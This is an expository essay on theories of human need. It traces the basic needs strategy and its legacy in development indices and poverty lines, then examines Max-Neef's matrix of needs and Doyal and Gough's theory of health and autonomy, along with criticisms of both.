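Emmerij puts most of the blame for the decline of the basic needs strategy on the debt crisis of the 1980s. Many developing countries had borrowed heavily in the 1970s, and when interest rates rose and commodity prices fell, they could not keep up their payments. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank lent them money on condition that they carried out *structural adjustment*, which usually meant cutting public spending, opening up to trade and giving markets a larger role. The basic needs strategy had little place in this programme because it relied on active governments.

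Basic services were especially vulnerable to cuts. Streeten and colleagues found that running costs often made up two-thirds of the total cost of such services. A government that has built a clinic must still pay the nurses every year, and the clinic is of little use if the government stops paying them.

Weisbrot and Ray (2011), in *The Scorecard on Development, 1960-2010*, found that growth in most low- and middle-income countries was much slower from 1980 to 2000 than in the previous two decades. Progress on life expectancy, child mortality and education slowed too. They reject the explanation that further gains had become harder. The comparison fits Emmerij's account, but it cannot separate the effects of adjustment from those of the debts that led to it or other causes such as AIDS.

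Emmerij had run the ILO programme, so he had some reason to blame outside events. But the slogan was in trouble before Mexico's default set off the debt crisis in 1982. In his foreword to *First Things First*, published in 1981, the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq wrote that it might be necessary to abandon the term "basic needs" to protect the objective. The approach probably declined because suspicion had already weakened international support for it, and the debt crisis then deprived governments of the money and freedom to pursue it themselves.

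### What survived

In 1990, Haq launched the United Nations' annual Human Development Reports, which Emmerij describes as basic needs in disguise. The reports' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income. The Pardee Center's *Physical Quality of Life (PQLI)* describes Morris's index as in many respects the predecessor of the Human Development Index, although Morris had left income out. The new index also had to weigh unlike things against one another, a problem that a book Haq co-wrote had called practically insoluble. The 2025 Human Development Report projected the smallest rise in the index since 1990, apart from the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021.

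The Millennium Development Goals, which the United Nations adopted after a summit in 2000, brought back targets with dates. They included achieving universal primary schooling and cutting child mortality by two-thirds by 2015. Emmerij welcomed the goals but complained that nobody had worked out, as the ILO had tried to, what kind of economy could meet them. The Sustainable Development Goals, which replaced them, run until 2030. In 2025, the United Nations reported that only 35 per cent of the targets it could assess were on track or making moderate progress, and that 18 per cent had gone backwards.

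Many poverty lines are also still based on basic needs. Streeten and colleagues describe a common method that starts with the cost of a minimal diet and adds an allowance for other spending. If the diet costs $1.80 a day and poor families spend 60 per cent of their money on food, the line is $1.80 ÷ 0.6, or $3. Many poor countries set their national lines roughly this way, and the World Bank bases its international line on national lines in low-income countries. In June 2025, it raised the international line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day and estimated that about 808 million people were below it that year. But a family above the line may still have no clean water or school nearby, which is why Streeten and colleagues thought income was not enough.

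The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes with researchers at Oxford, directly measures ten deprivations in each household, including undernourishment, a child out of school and a lack of safe water. Health and education each have a third of the weight, and the remaining third is split equally among six living conditions. A household is poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to at least a third. The 2025 edition counted 1.1 billion poor people in 109 countries.

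A household can therefore lack safe water, sanitation, electricity, clean cooking fuel and adequate housing and still count only as "vulnerable", because these deprivations have a combined weight of five-eighteenths, which is below the poverty threshold of one-third. Streeten and colleagues pointed out that if every need on a list were literally basic, no amount of one could make up for a shortage of another. They did not take "basic" that literally, and neither do those who measure poverty today.

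## Max-Neef's matrix of needs and the ways of meeting them

In the mid-1980s, a group of mainly Latin American researchers proposed a theory of need meant to avoid treating poor people as passive recipients of goods. In *Human Scale Development*, Max-Neef, Elizalde and Hopenhayn (1991) hold that all people have the same nine needs, but that each community should work out for itself how to meet them. The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef, the sociologist Antonio Elizalde and the philosopher Martin Hopenhayn first published the theory in Spanish in 1986, and grassroots organisations soon spread it through posters and comic books.

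### Needs, satisfiers and goods

People often assume that human needs are endless and that they vary between cultures and periods. Max-Neef and colleagues think this assumption confuses needs with the ways of meeting them. They distinguish three things:

- A *need*, such as the need for understanding, is something all people share.
- A *satisfier* is a way of being, having, doing or interacting that helps to meet a need. Studying is a satisfier of the need for understanding.
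- An *economic good* is an object that makes a satisfier more or less effective, as a book helps someone to study.

Max-Neef treats food and shelter as satisfiers of the need for subsistence, not as needs themselves. One satisfier can serve several needs. Breastfeeding, for example, gives a baby protection and affection as well as food. One need can also require several satisfiers.

Needs, satisfiers and goods change at different speeds. Needs change only as fast as the human species evolves. Satisfiers change over history and differ between cultures. Goods change with fashion and differ between social classes even within one culture.

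Boltvinik (2024), in *Contribuciones de Max Neef et al. a la teoría de las necesidades*, sets out the theory as fifteen postulates and broadly agrees with them, but finds that the distinction between satisfiers and goods often fails. It holds when the satisfier is an activity such as cooking, which a stove helps people to do. But a house protects people even when they are doing nothing, so there is no activity for it to assist. And when Max-Neef and colleagues list food as something people "have" in order to subsist, the satisfier is just the good under another name. This criticism is fair but minor, because the claim that needs are universal depends on the distinction between needs and everything else, not on the one between satisfiers and goods.

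It is less clear whether the nine needs are drives or requirements. Max-Neef and colleagues describe each need as both a deprivation and a potential, so the need for affection is also a capacity for affection. They say that needs motivate people, which suggests drives, but also that any need people do not adequately satisfy produces a "pathology", which suggests requirements. They argue that needs are universal because people everywhere want to satisfy their needs, but that would be true even if people in different places had quite different needs.

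### The nine needs and the matrix

The nine needs are subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. Max-Neef and colleagues use "idleness" to mean free time and peace of mind, in which people can play or daydream, and they insist it is not laziness.

They cross these nine needs with four "existential" categories to make a matrix of 36 cells, and list possible satisfiers in each cell. The row for understanding is:

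| Category | What belongs in it | Satisfiers of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Being | Personal or collective attributes | Critical conscience, receptiveness, curiosity, astonishment, discipline, intuition, rationality |
| Having | Institutions, norms, methods and laws | Literature, teachers, method, educational policies, communication policies |
| Doing | Actions | Investigate, study, experiment, educate, analyse, meditate |
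| Interacting | Places and times | Schools, universities, academies, groups, communities, the family |

"Interacting" translates the Spanish verb *estar*, which means to be in a place or state and has no exact English equivalent. The entries are only examples, and another community might fill the row differently.

The four columns make it harder to think only about possessions. A government that wants to improve understanding might otherwise count textbooks and forget to ask whether pupils are curious or have anywhere quiet to work. But Boltvinik finds the columns too rigid. The matrix lists friendships under "having", as if people owned them, along with health systems, which belong to a whole society.

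### Five kinds of satisfier

Max-Neef did not invent the idea of fundamental needs or the distinction between needs and satisfiers. Gasper's working paper *Manfred Max-Neef's model of human needs understood as a practical toolkit* traces both to earlier authors. Gasper thinks Max-Neef's own contribution was to show how varied satisfiers are and how a single satisfier can affect many needs, for better or worse. Max-Neef and colleagues sort satisfiers into five kinds:

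| Kind | Effect | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violator or destroyer | Undermines the need it is supposed to meet, and other needs too | Censorship and the arms race, both supposed to provide protection |
| Pseudo-satisfier | Gives people a false sense that they have met a need | Status symbols (identity), "a pill for every ill" (protection) |
| Inhibiting satisfier | Meets one need, usually to excess, in a way that obstructs others | An overprotective family, an authoritarian classroom |
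| Singular satisfier | Meets one need and has no effect on the others | Food programmes, insurance, guided tours |
| Synergic satisfier | Meets one need and helps to meet others | Breastfeeding, preventive medicine, democratic trade unions |

Suppose parents give their twelve-year-old daughter a phone to keep her safe. If she carries it only for emergencies, it is part of a singular satisfier, which serves only protection. If having it means she can take the bus alone and meet her friends, the arrangement is synergic, because it also serves freedom and affection. If her parents track her all day and call whenever she takes a different street, the arrangement is inhibiting, because it protects her but leaves her little freedom and teaches her little about looking after herself. The tracking is a pseudo-satisfier if it reassures them that she is safely at school when the real danger is a bully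 in her class. If a violent relative gets into the account and uses it to find her, the tracking has become a violator.

The same phone can affect people differently depending on how they use it, so we cannot classify a satisfier without knowing how people use it and how it affects them. Max-Neef and colleagues accept that effects vary with circumstances, but their tables give each example a fixed place. Boltvinik disputes several of these placements. For instance, the tables list exile as a violator of protection, although going into exile is sometimes the only way to stay alive. Boltvinik also doubts that an authoritarian classroom gives pupils much understanding. If it does not, it is a pseudo-satisfier.

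Max-Neef and colleagues also claim that the first four kinds come from outside the community, through the state, advertising or custom, while synergic satisfiers come from the grassroots. This does not fit their own examples very well, since an overprotective family is as much a part of the community as a trade union. They do allow that a state can start a synergic process, and a national vaccination campaign might be an example. It is better to judge satisfiers by their effects and to investigate separately who tends to produce the good ones.

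### How a community fills in the matrix

Max-Neef and colleagues describe a two-day workshop for about fifty people. On the first day, five groups of ten each fill an empty matrix with whatever prevents people in their society from meeting their needs. They spend two hours on each column. In the evening, volunteers combine the five matrices into one and remove the repetitions. The next morning, they cut it into nine strips, one for each need, and nine new groups choose the most important entry in each cell. Everyone then discusses the result.

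If there is time, the participants fill in a second matrix describing the society they would like, without looking at the first, so that they do not just write down opposites. Finally, they look for satisfiers, preferably synergic ones, that could take them from the society in the first matrix to the one in the second, and ask whether the community could provide them without outside help.

In 1987, fifty university officials and academics went through the first part of this exercise in Bogotá. Their final list had twelve items, including aggressiveness, obedience, apathy, censorship and repressive institutions. They concluded that Colombia's underlying problem was fear, and that policies aimed only at violence might address the wrong problem. Fear was not on the list, so this conclusion was the participants' interpretation, and another group might have read the list differently.

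*Sustainable development in times of economic crisis*, by Guillen-Royo, Guardiola and Garcia-Quero, describes three workshops they held in Granada, Spain, in 2014, when more than a third of the province's workforce was unemployed. Fourteen of the 16 participants had no job. The first workshop produced a negative matrix dominated by fear and powerlessness. A different group attended the second and imagined a city with better education, universal coverage of basic needs, more say in local decisions, and more natural and social spaces. The two groups met in the third workshop and decided that people should get more involved, for example by joining existing projects, such as an organic farming cooperative, instead of starting their own.

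Guillen-Royo and colleagues stress that jobs and economic growth were not the main topics, even though most participants were unemployed. This is some evidence that unemployed people want more than a wage. But only four of the matrix's 36 cells are about subsistence, so any group that fills it in will spend most of its time on other things. Jobs did come up, since participants wanted people to meet their basic needs largely through decent, flexible work. Also, only 16 of the 129 people invited agreed to come, and they may have been unusually interested in civic life, although their personal goals were similar to everyone else's.

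A workshop may also lead to little change. Spiering and Barrera (2021), in *Testing the quality of transformative science methods*, point out that the original method has no stage for checking what happened next. Each has developed a version that includes one, and in Spiering's version participants agree on who will do what, and by when. In Peru, Guillen-Royo stayed to help participants set up two projects they had ranked as especially synergic, an organic vegetable garden and a school for parents. Guillen-Royo has also warned that one-off workshops can leave people feeling less able to change things.

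Researchers have since adapted the method to many other subjects. Brand-Correa and Steinberger (2022), for example, used it in Colombia, Zambia and Nepal to study how energy-dependent services help people meet their needs. Gasper (2023), in *Understanding Max-Neef's model of human needs as a practical toolkit*, argues that we should understand the model through uses like these. On this reading, the list of needs is a set of prompts, which can help a group notice a problem it had overlooked even if the list has one item too many. But anyone who wants to tell a government, or another community, what all human beings need has to show that the list is true.

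### Few, universal and unranked

Max-Neef and colleagues claim that needs are few, but any list can be short if its headings are broad enough. They want every conceivable satisfier to fit under at least one of the nine needs. This makes the list convenient but a tenth need hard to discover, because people can always treat a new candidate as a satisfier of an old one. Maslow, for example, counts self-esteem as a need, but the matrix lists it as a satisfier of affection, identity and freedom. Doyal and Gough, who also speak of satisfiers, recognise only two basic needs. These theorists may largely agree about what people should have and disagree about which items to call needs.

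Boltvinik compares Max-Neef's nine needs with eight other lists, including Maslow's and Doyal and Gough's. All eight include something like subsistence, and most include understanding in some form. Identity appears on only one, by the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, and freedom appears on none. Freedom's absence is partly a matter of labels, because Boltvinik counts autonomy separately while admitting that one could connect the two. Agreement between lists is weak evidence that they are right, since later theorists had often read earlier ones.

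The claim that needs are the same in every culture and period is harder to support. Max-Neef and colleagues admit that there is little evidence for it and appeal instead to common sense. They also think that seven of the needs go back to the origins of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, but that identity probably appeared later and freedom much later still. They leave out transcendence because it is not yet universal, though they expect it to become so. If freedom became a need at some point, people before then did not need it. Max-Neef and colleagues do not say when this happened or how anyone could tell.

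The workshops are weak evidence that these needs are universal. Groups in Britain, Sweden, Bolivia and Argentina all found something to write in every row, but the organisers had supplied the rows. People would probably have filled in a row for honour or victory too.

Max-Neef and colleagues reject Maslow's hierarchy and say that no need except subsistence takes precedence. But they also say that every need has a "pre-systemic threshold", below which the urge to satisfy it may override all others. Hunger is the clearest case, but they think a total lack of affection or a loss of identity can also drive people to self-destruction. Boltvinik objects that this leaves open which need would dominate in a person who lacked everything, a question that Maslow's theory does answer.

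Tay and Diener's survey, described earlier, fits the idea of unranked needs fairly well. Martin and Hill found that autonomy made little difference to people without the basics, which is what we would expect if subsistence has a threshold. However, both studies measured well-being, not urges. They also don't show that all needs matter equally, since two needs can contribute to well-being independently even if one contributes far more.

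### How to show that something is not a need

Critics can test the list against the claim that every unmet need produces a pathology. If people in several societies can go without something for years and come to no harm, it is not a need in the sense of a requirement.

Idleness is a good candidate for testing whether a need belongs on Max-Neef's list. Researchers could compare people who eat and sleep enough but have almost no free time with similar people who have plenty. Both groups must sleep enough because Max-Neef and colleagues list rest as a satisfier of subsistence, so exhaustion would be evidence about that need instead. If the busy people were just as healthy and managed their lives just as well, idleness should come off the list. If they fared worse, but only because they never saw their friends, then they lacked affection, and free time was a satisfier of it. Max-Neef and colleagues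 come close to raising a similar doubt when they say that idleness and creation seem to be inseparable.

Researchers would have to agree on what counts as going without idleness before they looked at anyone's health. Otherwise, if anything can count as a satisfier, a defender can always find one for people who are well and declare it missing for people who are ill. A defender could say, for example, that the busy people were getting their idleness somewhere, perhaps by daydreaming at work, and this might be true. The problem is not unique to Max-Neef. Kermavnar, Avsec and colleagues (2024) reviewed the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure basic needs, and found inconsistent lists and conflicting ways of developing and checking the measures.

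### What the lack of thresholds costs

Max-Neef and colleagues prefer to speak of "poverties". Anyone who does not adequately satisfy a need is poor in that respect, so a rich person can be poor in affection. But Max-Neef and colleagues do not say how much is adequate. Without a minimum, nobody can count how many people are poor in affection or tell whether the number is falling.

It also becomes hard to tell serious problems from small ones. About forty business people and activists filled in a matrix for Britain, and their entries included malnourishment, homelessness, package holidays and the British weather. When they chose the most important entries for subsistence, they picked self-indulgence, unsustainability, pollution and disharmony with nature. Malnourishment and homelessness did not make the final matrix. People who were hungry or homeless might have chosen differently.

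Counting the needs that a satisfier serves does not settle which satisfier a community should choose. In the tables in *Human Scale Development*, democratic community organisations serve seven needs and curative medicine only one. If a village can afford either a meeting hall or a clinic, the hall therefore looks far more synergic. But if children there are dying of infections that a nurse could treat, the village should build the clinic.

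Max-Neef and colleagues could reply that these children are below the threshold for subsistence, which therefore comes first. This is the right answer here, but they define the threshold by how severe the *feeling* of deprivation is. In the village described earlier, where the soil lacks iodine, nobody feels deprived, so nobody would write "iodine" in a cell of the matrix. Max-Neef and colleagues scorn programmes that assume people who suffer do not know why, and they are often right to. A workshop can also help people recognise things they had stopped noticing. One man in Granada said that "we need things that we do not know we need", giving trips to the countryside as an example. But the villagers could discuss their needs for two days and still not learn what is wrong with the soil unless someone tested it and told them.

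## Doyal and Gough's argument that health and autonomy are the basic needs

A theory of need can cover harms that nobody notices, such as the villagers' lack of iodine, if it starts from what people must have in order to act rather than from what they feel. Doyal and Gough take this approach in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), arguing that everyone needs physical health and autonomy and has a right to the optimal satisfaction of both.

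### From goals to needs

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has goals and some idea, however vague, of a good life.
2. To pursue any goal, people have to take part in some form of social life.
3. People come to serious harm when something fundamentally disables them from doing so.
4. Nobody can act at all without a living body that works reasonably well and the ability to choose.
5. A basic need is whatever everyone must have to avoid serious harm.
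6. So everyone has basic needs for physical health and autonomy.

Doyal (1997), in *Human Need and the Right of Patients to Privacy*, explains that people develop their skills and their sense of who they are by taking part in society. This partly answers the objection that some goals, such as a hermit's, do not require a social life. A hermit learned to speak, cook and pray from other people and could not have become a hermit without them, but this does not show that he still has to take part in society.

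Pölzler (2021), in *Basic needs in normative contexts*, reports that most theorists link basic needs to serious harm but disagree about what that harm is. Doyal and Gough have not always defined it in the same way either. Gough, in *Lists and thresholds*, a later defence of the theory, treats disablement in pursuing one's own vision of the good and impaired participation in society as two descriptions of the same thing. Doyal and Gough (1991), in *Physical Health and Autonomy*, a chapter of the book, mention only participation. But suppose a young man in a fishing village longs to be an astronomer. He is healthy, popular and good at fishing, and takes a full part in village life, but he cannot pursue the life he wants because no school within reach teaches mathematics. He has not suffered serious harm if it means impaired participation, but he and a great many other people may well have if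 it means disablement in pursuing their own vision of the good.

The inference from people's need to act to their need for health also requires another premise. Action requires a working body, but a man with tuberculosis can still act, so this shows only that everyone needs *some* health. Doyal adds the claim that people's capacity to participate successfully is proportional to their health and autonomy. This cannot be exactly right, because an Olympic runner does not participate more successfully than everybody else. But the argument requires only that serious illness usually stops people from doing much of what they want to do, which is true.

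### The debt to Kant

Doyal and Gough describe their reasoning as neo-Kantian. They credit Immanuel Kant with showing that people can act, and be responsible for what they do, only if they have a living body and the mental competence to deliberate and choose. They took from him the method of asking what must be in place before anyone can act. They acknowledge that Kant was not directly concerned with needs.

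Doyal and Gough mean much less by autonomy than Kant did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought an autonomous will makes its own law, and he excluded feelings, habits and everything else that makes one person different from another. A woman who visits her brother because she misses him is not acting autonomously in Kant's sense, but she is in Doyal and Gough's, as long as she understands what she is doing and has chosen to do it.

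The lower standard makes it much easier to believe that people everywhere need autonomy. But Doyal and Gough cannot borrow Kant's reasons for thinking autonomy gives people special moral worth, because those reasons concern a more demanding kind of autonomy. They need a separate argument that anyone has a duty to protect the less demanding kind.

### What autonomy depends on

Autonomy of agency is the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It includes forming aims, having beliefs about how to achieve them, and checking those beliefs against the evidence. Doyal and Gough think it depends on a person's mental capacity, cultural understanding, and opportunities.

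A woman who has moved to a foreign city might hardly ever leave her flat because she is too depressed to want to go out. She might also stay in because she doesn't speak the language or know how people there expect her to behave, or because her husband locks the door. Her autonomy is low in each case, but she needs treatment in the first, teaching in the second and a way out of the flat in the third.

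By *mental capacity*, Doyal and Gough mean emotional as well as intellectual abilities. They list six signs that a person has even minimal autonomy. Such a person can form the aims and beliefs common in their society, is confident enough to want to act, and sometimes acts on consistent aims that they communicate to others. They also recognise their actions as their own, understand the practical limits on what they can achieve, and can take responsibility for what they do. Because it is hard to say how much rationality is enough, Doyal and Gough prefer to look for the serious disablement that results when one of these abilities is missing.

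*Cultural understanding* is knowledge of oneself, one's society and its expectations. People get it from teachers, whose methods should encourage them to ask questions and keep learning.

*Opportunities* are chances to do things that matter in one's society. Gough admits that the minimum is hard to set, since even the most oppressed people make choices. This difficulty applies to the contented people described earlier, who have never made an important decision. They choose what to cook and whom to talk to, so they have some autonomy, and if they want to live as others tell them to, it is not obvious that anything prevents them. Under the theory, they have an unmet need only if the opportunities they lack are ones everybody must have, and the derivation does not establish which those are.

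Doyal later used mental capacity, understanding and opportunity to argue that people need privacy. People learn better if they can make mistakes without an audience. They gain emotional confidence from intimate relationships, in which they can show weaknesses they would hide in public. They also have fewer opportunities if others, including the government, interfere in their private lives. He adds that privacy is of little value to people with nothing to do in private, such as old people without relatives, money or decent housing, who may have plenty of privacy but be lonely.

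### Critical autonomy

*Critical autonomy* is the further ability to compare the rules of different cultures, question those of one's own, work with others to change them and, in extreme cases, leave. It requires political freedom as well as everything that autonomy of agency requires. Doyal and Gough accept that many oppressed people think critically and creatively all the time, so they define critical autonomy by the freedoms people have, not by how well they think. Under this definition, a dissident who writes brilliant attacks on the government from prison lacks critical autonomy.

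The derivation supports autonomy of agency much better than critical autonomy, because people can work, marry and bring up children under a dictatorship without any power to change its rules. Doyal and Gough's own example of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* illustrates the problem. In a passage quoted in Soper's (1993) review of their book, they say that if needs were only a matter of preference, nothing would be wrong with Huxley's society, where drugs, sex and ignorance keep people content. Most readers do think something is wrong with it, but its citizens are mostly healthy and take part in it very successfully. They mainly lack the ability to question their society, and a theory that defines serious harm as impaired participation does not explain why they need that ability.

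### The reply to relativism

Cultural relativists hold that what people need depends on their culture, so outsiders have no neutral standard for judging whether anyone is deprived. Relativists have reason to distrust people who claim to have one. In *Thinking About Human Need*, a reply to critics, Doyal (1993) admits that self-appointed authorities have often used the word "need" to justify their power over others. However, people can abuse a true claim. For example, a colonial official who forced villagers to move away from a marsh for the sake of their health may have been right that it bred malaria.

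Doyal and Gough argue that relativists contradict themselves. They find forms of relativism in orthodox economics, liberalism, Marxism and the criticism of cultural imperialism, among others, and think that relativists of every kind reject universal standards but then rely on one to defend the society they favour. A critic of cultural imperialism, for example, may say that no moral standard applies to every culture, but also that no culture should dominate another, which is itself a universal standard.

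This is a good argument against relativists who condemn things, but it does not apply to a relativist who condemns nothing. It also does not show which universal standard is correct. The critic of imperialism could give up relativism and keep only the rule against domination. Doyal and Gough might answer that domination is bad because it prevents people from running their own lives, so autonomy matters after all. But the critic may care about the autonomy of whole peoples, and think a people can be free even if its customs leave some of its members with few choices.

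Doyal and Gough also reply to some relativists' claim that each culture has its own idea of health and that nobody can rationally choose between them. They consider people from different cultures who contract what Western medicine calls tuberculosis. One patient may blame bacteria and another a curse, but although these explanations are incompatible, both patients suffer the same disability. They grow weak and have to stop working.

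Depression is a harder case, because its symptoms are largely thoughts and feelings. Doyal and Gough cite evidence that sufferers in widely different cultures share core symptoms, including hopelessness, indecision, a sense of futility and lack of energy, and that these disable people in similar ways. This evidence depends on how researchers identify sufferers. If they look for people with hopelessness and low energy, they will find them everywhere, and may miss a local form of distress that does not fit the description. Still, someone who cannot get out of bed or make decisions will struggle as much to farm as to run an office.

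The two illnesses support the claims about physical health and mental capacity, but offer little support for a universal minimum of opportunities, since societies disagree about which activities matter and who should be allowed to do them.

Soper has many criticisms of the theory but still thinks it is more progressive than relativism, because people who do not care about others' deprivation can use respect for cultural difference as an excuse. This is a good reason to distrust some people who appeal to relativism, but it is not evidence that relativism is false.

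### From duties to rights

Even if everybody needs health and autonomy, it does not follow that anybody has to provide them. As Doyal points out, forty million Americans had inadequate access to health care in the 1990s, and recognising their need had not led everyone to agree that they had a right to it. He and Gough therefore try to derive the right from demands that people already make of one another:

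1. Every social group expects its members to carry out certain duties.
2. People can have a duty only if they are able to carry it out.
3. So a group that gives people duties must accept that they have a right to whatever need satisfaction they require to carry them out.
4. In a large group, members cannot personally meet the needs of strangers, so they must support institutions that will.

Gough thinks this is a plausible account of what a welfare state is. He says only a state can guarantee such rights, although it does not have to provide the goods and services itself. He and Doyal also think the commitment extends to strangers in every country.

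Doyal illustrates the argument with parents, whom every society expects to see to their children's education. Parents who are seriously ill, or who never learned much themselves, may be unable to do it. Anyone who really holds them responsible, he argues, has a duty to help them get what they lack.

This may not follow. If people have a duty only when they can carry it out, a group can avoid contradiction by excusing those who cannot. Villagers do not expect a man with a broken leg to help with the harvest, and a father who cannot pay school fees may have no duty to pay them. Doyal replies that people who believe something is good must want others to be able to achieve it, or they do not think it is "that good after all". This is convincing about schooling, because the neighbours would hardly be satisfied if they excused the father and his daughter never learned to read. But then their reason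 to help is that her education matters, whether or not they gave her father a duty to pay for it.

The argument also justifies rights only to what people's duties require. Suppose a landowner expects his labourers to plough, pay their rent and keep quiet. He must let them have enough food and medicine to work, but he does not have to let them go to school or criticise him. Doyal says that people can be the best possible citizens only with optimal levels of health and autonomy. The landowner would be a tyrant if he answered that he does not want the best possible citizens, but he would not be contradicting himself.

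### People who bear no duties

A newborn baby has no duties, and neither do people whose cognitive disabilities are so severe that they cannot understand what a duty is. If the right to need satisfaction comes only from duties, they do not have it, even though a hungry baby's claim to be fed is among the strongest there are.

Doyal and Gough could say that the baby will have duties one day, and that a society which expects things of adults must look after children. This covers most babies, but not one who will die of an incurable illness before the age of two, and nobody thinks it is permissible to let that baby go hungry. They could also say that the baby's parents have a duty to feed it and therefore a right to the food. That would get the baby fed, but the right would belong to the parents. If the parents abandoned the baby, somebody else would need to have a duty to feed it, and the argument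 does not explain why anyone would have that duty.

Doyal and Gough's definition of serious harm makes it hard to give the simpler reason why others should feed the baby, which is that it will otherwise be seriously harmed. If harm means being disabled in pursuing one's vision of the good, a baby cannot be harmed, because it has no such vision. Defining harm as impaired social participation works a little better, since a baby takes part in family life, as does a severely disabled adult whose relatives know what makes her laugh. But this still seems the wrong explanation of why it is bad to leave either of them in pain.

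Davies (2023), in *What Do ‘Humans’ Need?*, includes Doyal and Gough among the theorists who think needs have moral force because they are universal, and argues that autonomy is not universal. Davies stresses that many people with cognitive disabilities form goals and value their independence. A few cannot, but they can still have good lives, for example because they are happy or have loving relationships. A theory that makes autonomy essential to a good enough life implies that these people can never have one. This could affect their medical care if doctors relied on the theory to decide whether life-sustaining treatment was in their interests.

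Davies doubts that helping people move closer to autonomy is worthwhile if they will never reach it, as a defender of the theory might claim. Theorists set a threshold at autonomy because reaching it makes such a difference to a person's life, but this does not explain why getting closer without reaching it is valuable. Some people would benefit much more from better company or more comfortable care. *Human Rights and the Minimally Good Life* raises a similar problem for theories on which human rights protect autonomy, which cannot explain why people who lack autonomy have a right to have their needs met.

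Philosophers of disability have not settled the matter either. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* examines the dispute between Eva Feder Kittay and Jeff McMahan over infants with severe cognitive disabilities. It concludes that neither philosopher's theory is enough to support their conclusions, which depend instead on deep convictions about who belongs to the community of moral equals. The argument from duties has the same weakness, because it begins with the members of a group and assumes they can all have duties.

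The smallest amendment to the theory is to say that everyone needs health, and that everyone who has or could develop the capacity for autonomy needs autonomy too. Doyal and Gough would also have to change how they value close relationships. In their theory, people need these relationships chiefly because they support autonomy, but a woman who will never be autonomous needs loving relationships as much as anyone else does.

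### Sex, religion and the limits of the list

Soper describes a dilemma for any theory of universal need. An abstract claim about needs is hard to dispute but gives governments no guidance, while a detailed one may just describe what the theorist's own culture values. Hardly anyone would disagree with Aristotle that people need whatever life and the good require. But if he had gone into detail, Soper suggests, he might have said that male citizens needed good meat, wine and leisure, and that women and slaves needed something else.

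Health and autonomy are fairly abstract too, and Soper credits Doyal and Gough with facing the dilemma directly. They respond by keeping the two basic needs general and using scientific and anthropological evidence about what supports them in every culture to derive a list of eleven "intermediate needs".

Soper also calls their lists "somewhat puritanical and limited". Sexual relationships are not on them, because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without sex, and religion is missing for a similar reason. In *Needs in Political Theory*, Boss considers someone whose vision of the good revolves around spiritual fulfilment. By Doyal and Gough's own definition, this person seems to come to serious harm if denied the chance of it.

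Doyal and Gough have a partial answer. A government that closes the temples takes away an opportunity that matters to believers, and so reduces their autonomy. Everyone needs the freedom to worship, which atheists can have without using it. Gough concedes that the book paid too little attention to this kind of distinction. He notes that fasting differs from starving, and celibacy from enforced abstinence. But the answer works less well when nobody is to blame for what a person lacks. A lonely widower may be free to find a partner and never meet one. Unless his health or his ability to run his life suffers, the theory does not count a partner among his needs, though he may miss one more than anything else.

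Boss also finds it inconsistent that the longer list includes safe birth control and child-bearing, which not everybody needs. Doyal and Gough make an exception for the biological difference between men and women, and Boss asks why biology should justify an exception when faith and culture do not. Doyal and Gough could avoid this objection by treating safe childbirth like dialysis, as a particular case of the general need for health. More broadly, Boss complains that the theory escapes relativism only by appealing to human nature. Doyal and Gough can accept much of that, since they think human bodies and minds are alike enough for the same illnesses to disable people everywhere.

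### Two theories in one

The economist Des Gasper's criticism is more damaging. Gough reports that Gasper, in *Needs and basic needs* (1996), accuses the theory of "parsimony", because it leaves out everything that is not universally necessary for participation, and of "over-reach", because it uses the avoidance of harm to justify too much. Critical autonomy raises large political questions and needs a stronger defence of its own. A right to have one's health needs met optimally is also hard to justify when medicine can keep elderly people alive at vast cost.

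Gasper argues that Doyal and Gough have two theories, a narrow one about the minimum that decency requires and a broad one about human flourishing, and that each is useful for different purposes. People with very different values may agree that nobody should starve, but that agreement is likely to break down if accepting the same theory also means accepting that everyone must be able to challenge their traditions.

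Gough accepts that this criticism is "well taken", but replies that it applies even more strongly to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's rival list. That may be true, but it does not help his own. He also thinks the distinction between the two levels of autonomy gives the theory a firmer basis than Gasper allows. The distinction separates the narrow theory from the broad one, but that alone does not justify the broad one.

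Gough's last point is better. He cites Amartya Sen's argument that people cannot properly understand their economic needs without free discussion. If patients can complain about a closed clinic, for example, officials are more likely to find out about it. This is a good reason to want political freedom in every country. But it makes political freedom a means of meeting other needs, so someone who already had good health care and reliable officials would have less reason to want it.

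### Whether autonomy is a Western value

Another common objection is that autonomy is an ideal of individualistic Western societies and that people elsewhere may care more about family, duty or harmony. Doyal and Gough expected the charge of individualism and devoted a chapter of the book to the social side of autonomy. They argue that individuals can meet their needs only in a society that produces goods, brings up children, passes on its culture and maintains some kind of political authority. But they insist that the needs belong to individuals, so a community that prospers while some of its members are ill or confined has not met those members' needs.

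Autonomy of agency survives the objection fairly well because it does not require independence from other people. A daughter who considers her parents' reasons and agrees to marry the man they have chosen exercises it as much as one who elopes, but one whose parents lock her in her room until the wedding does not. Even societies that prize obedience rely on people who can understand instructions, plan ahead and take responsibility for mistakes. Gough says that he and Doyal designed the needs for health and autonomy of agency to fit all human societies, as a sort of lowest common denominator.

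He does not say the same of critical autonomy, which is more open to the objection. A healthy and contented nun in a strict order may regard the freedom to rewrite its rules as worthless or even harmful, and she may be right about her own life as things stand.

Doyal and Gough could still defend critical autonomy as a protection against harm. If the order changed its rules and barred the nun from seeing a doctor, she would need to be able to object or leave. Most people cannot know whether the rules they live under will come to harm them. This argument rests on health and ordinary agency, which people in any culture have reason to want, so it does not assume that questioning traditions is good in itself. But it makes critical autonomy more like insurance than food, since some people will live without it and never come to harm.

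## From basic needs to measurable standards in Doyal and Gough

Even if a government accepts that everyone needs health and autonomy, it still has to decide what to build, teach or pay for. It cannot copy another country's list of goods, because satisfiers, the things that meet these needs, vary between cultures. Doyal and Gough therefore look for *universal satisfier characteristics*, the properties of goods, services, activities and relationships that improve health or autonomy in every culture.

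A felt tent in Mongolia and a flat in Glasgow are very different objects, but people need each of them to keep out the weather and the animals that spread disease. An inspector can check any dwelling for these two properties, just as a nutritionist can count the calories in lentils or beef. Gough says that he and Doyal adapted this distinction between goods and their characteristics from Amartya Sen, who had followed the economist Kelvin Lancaster.

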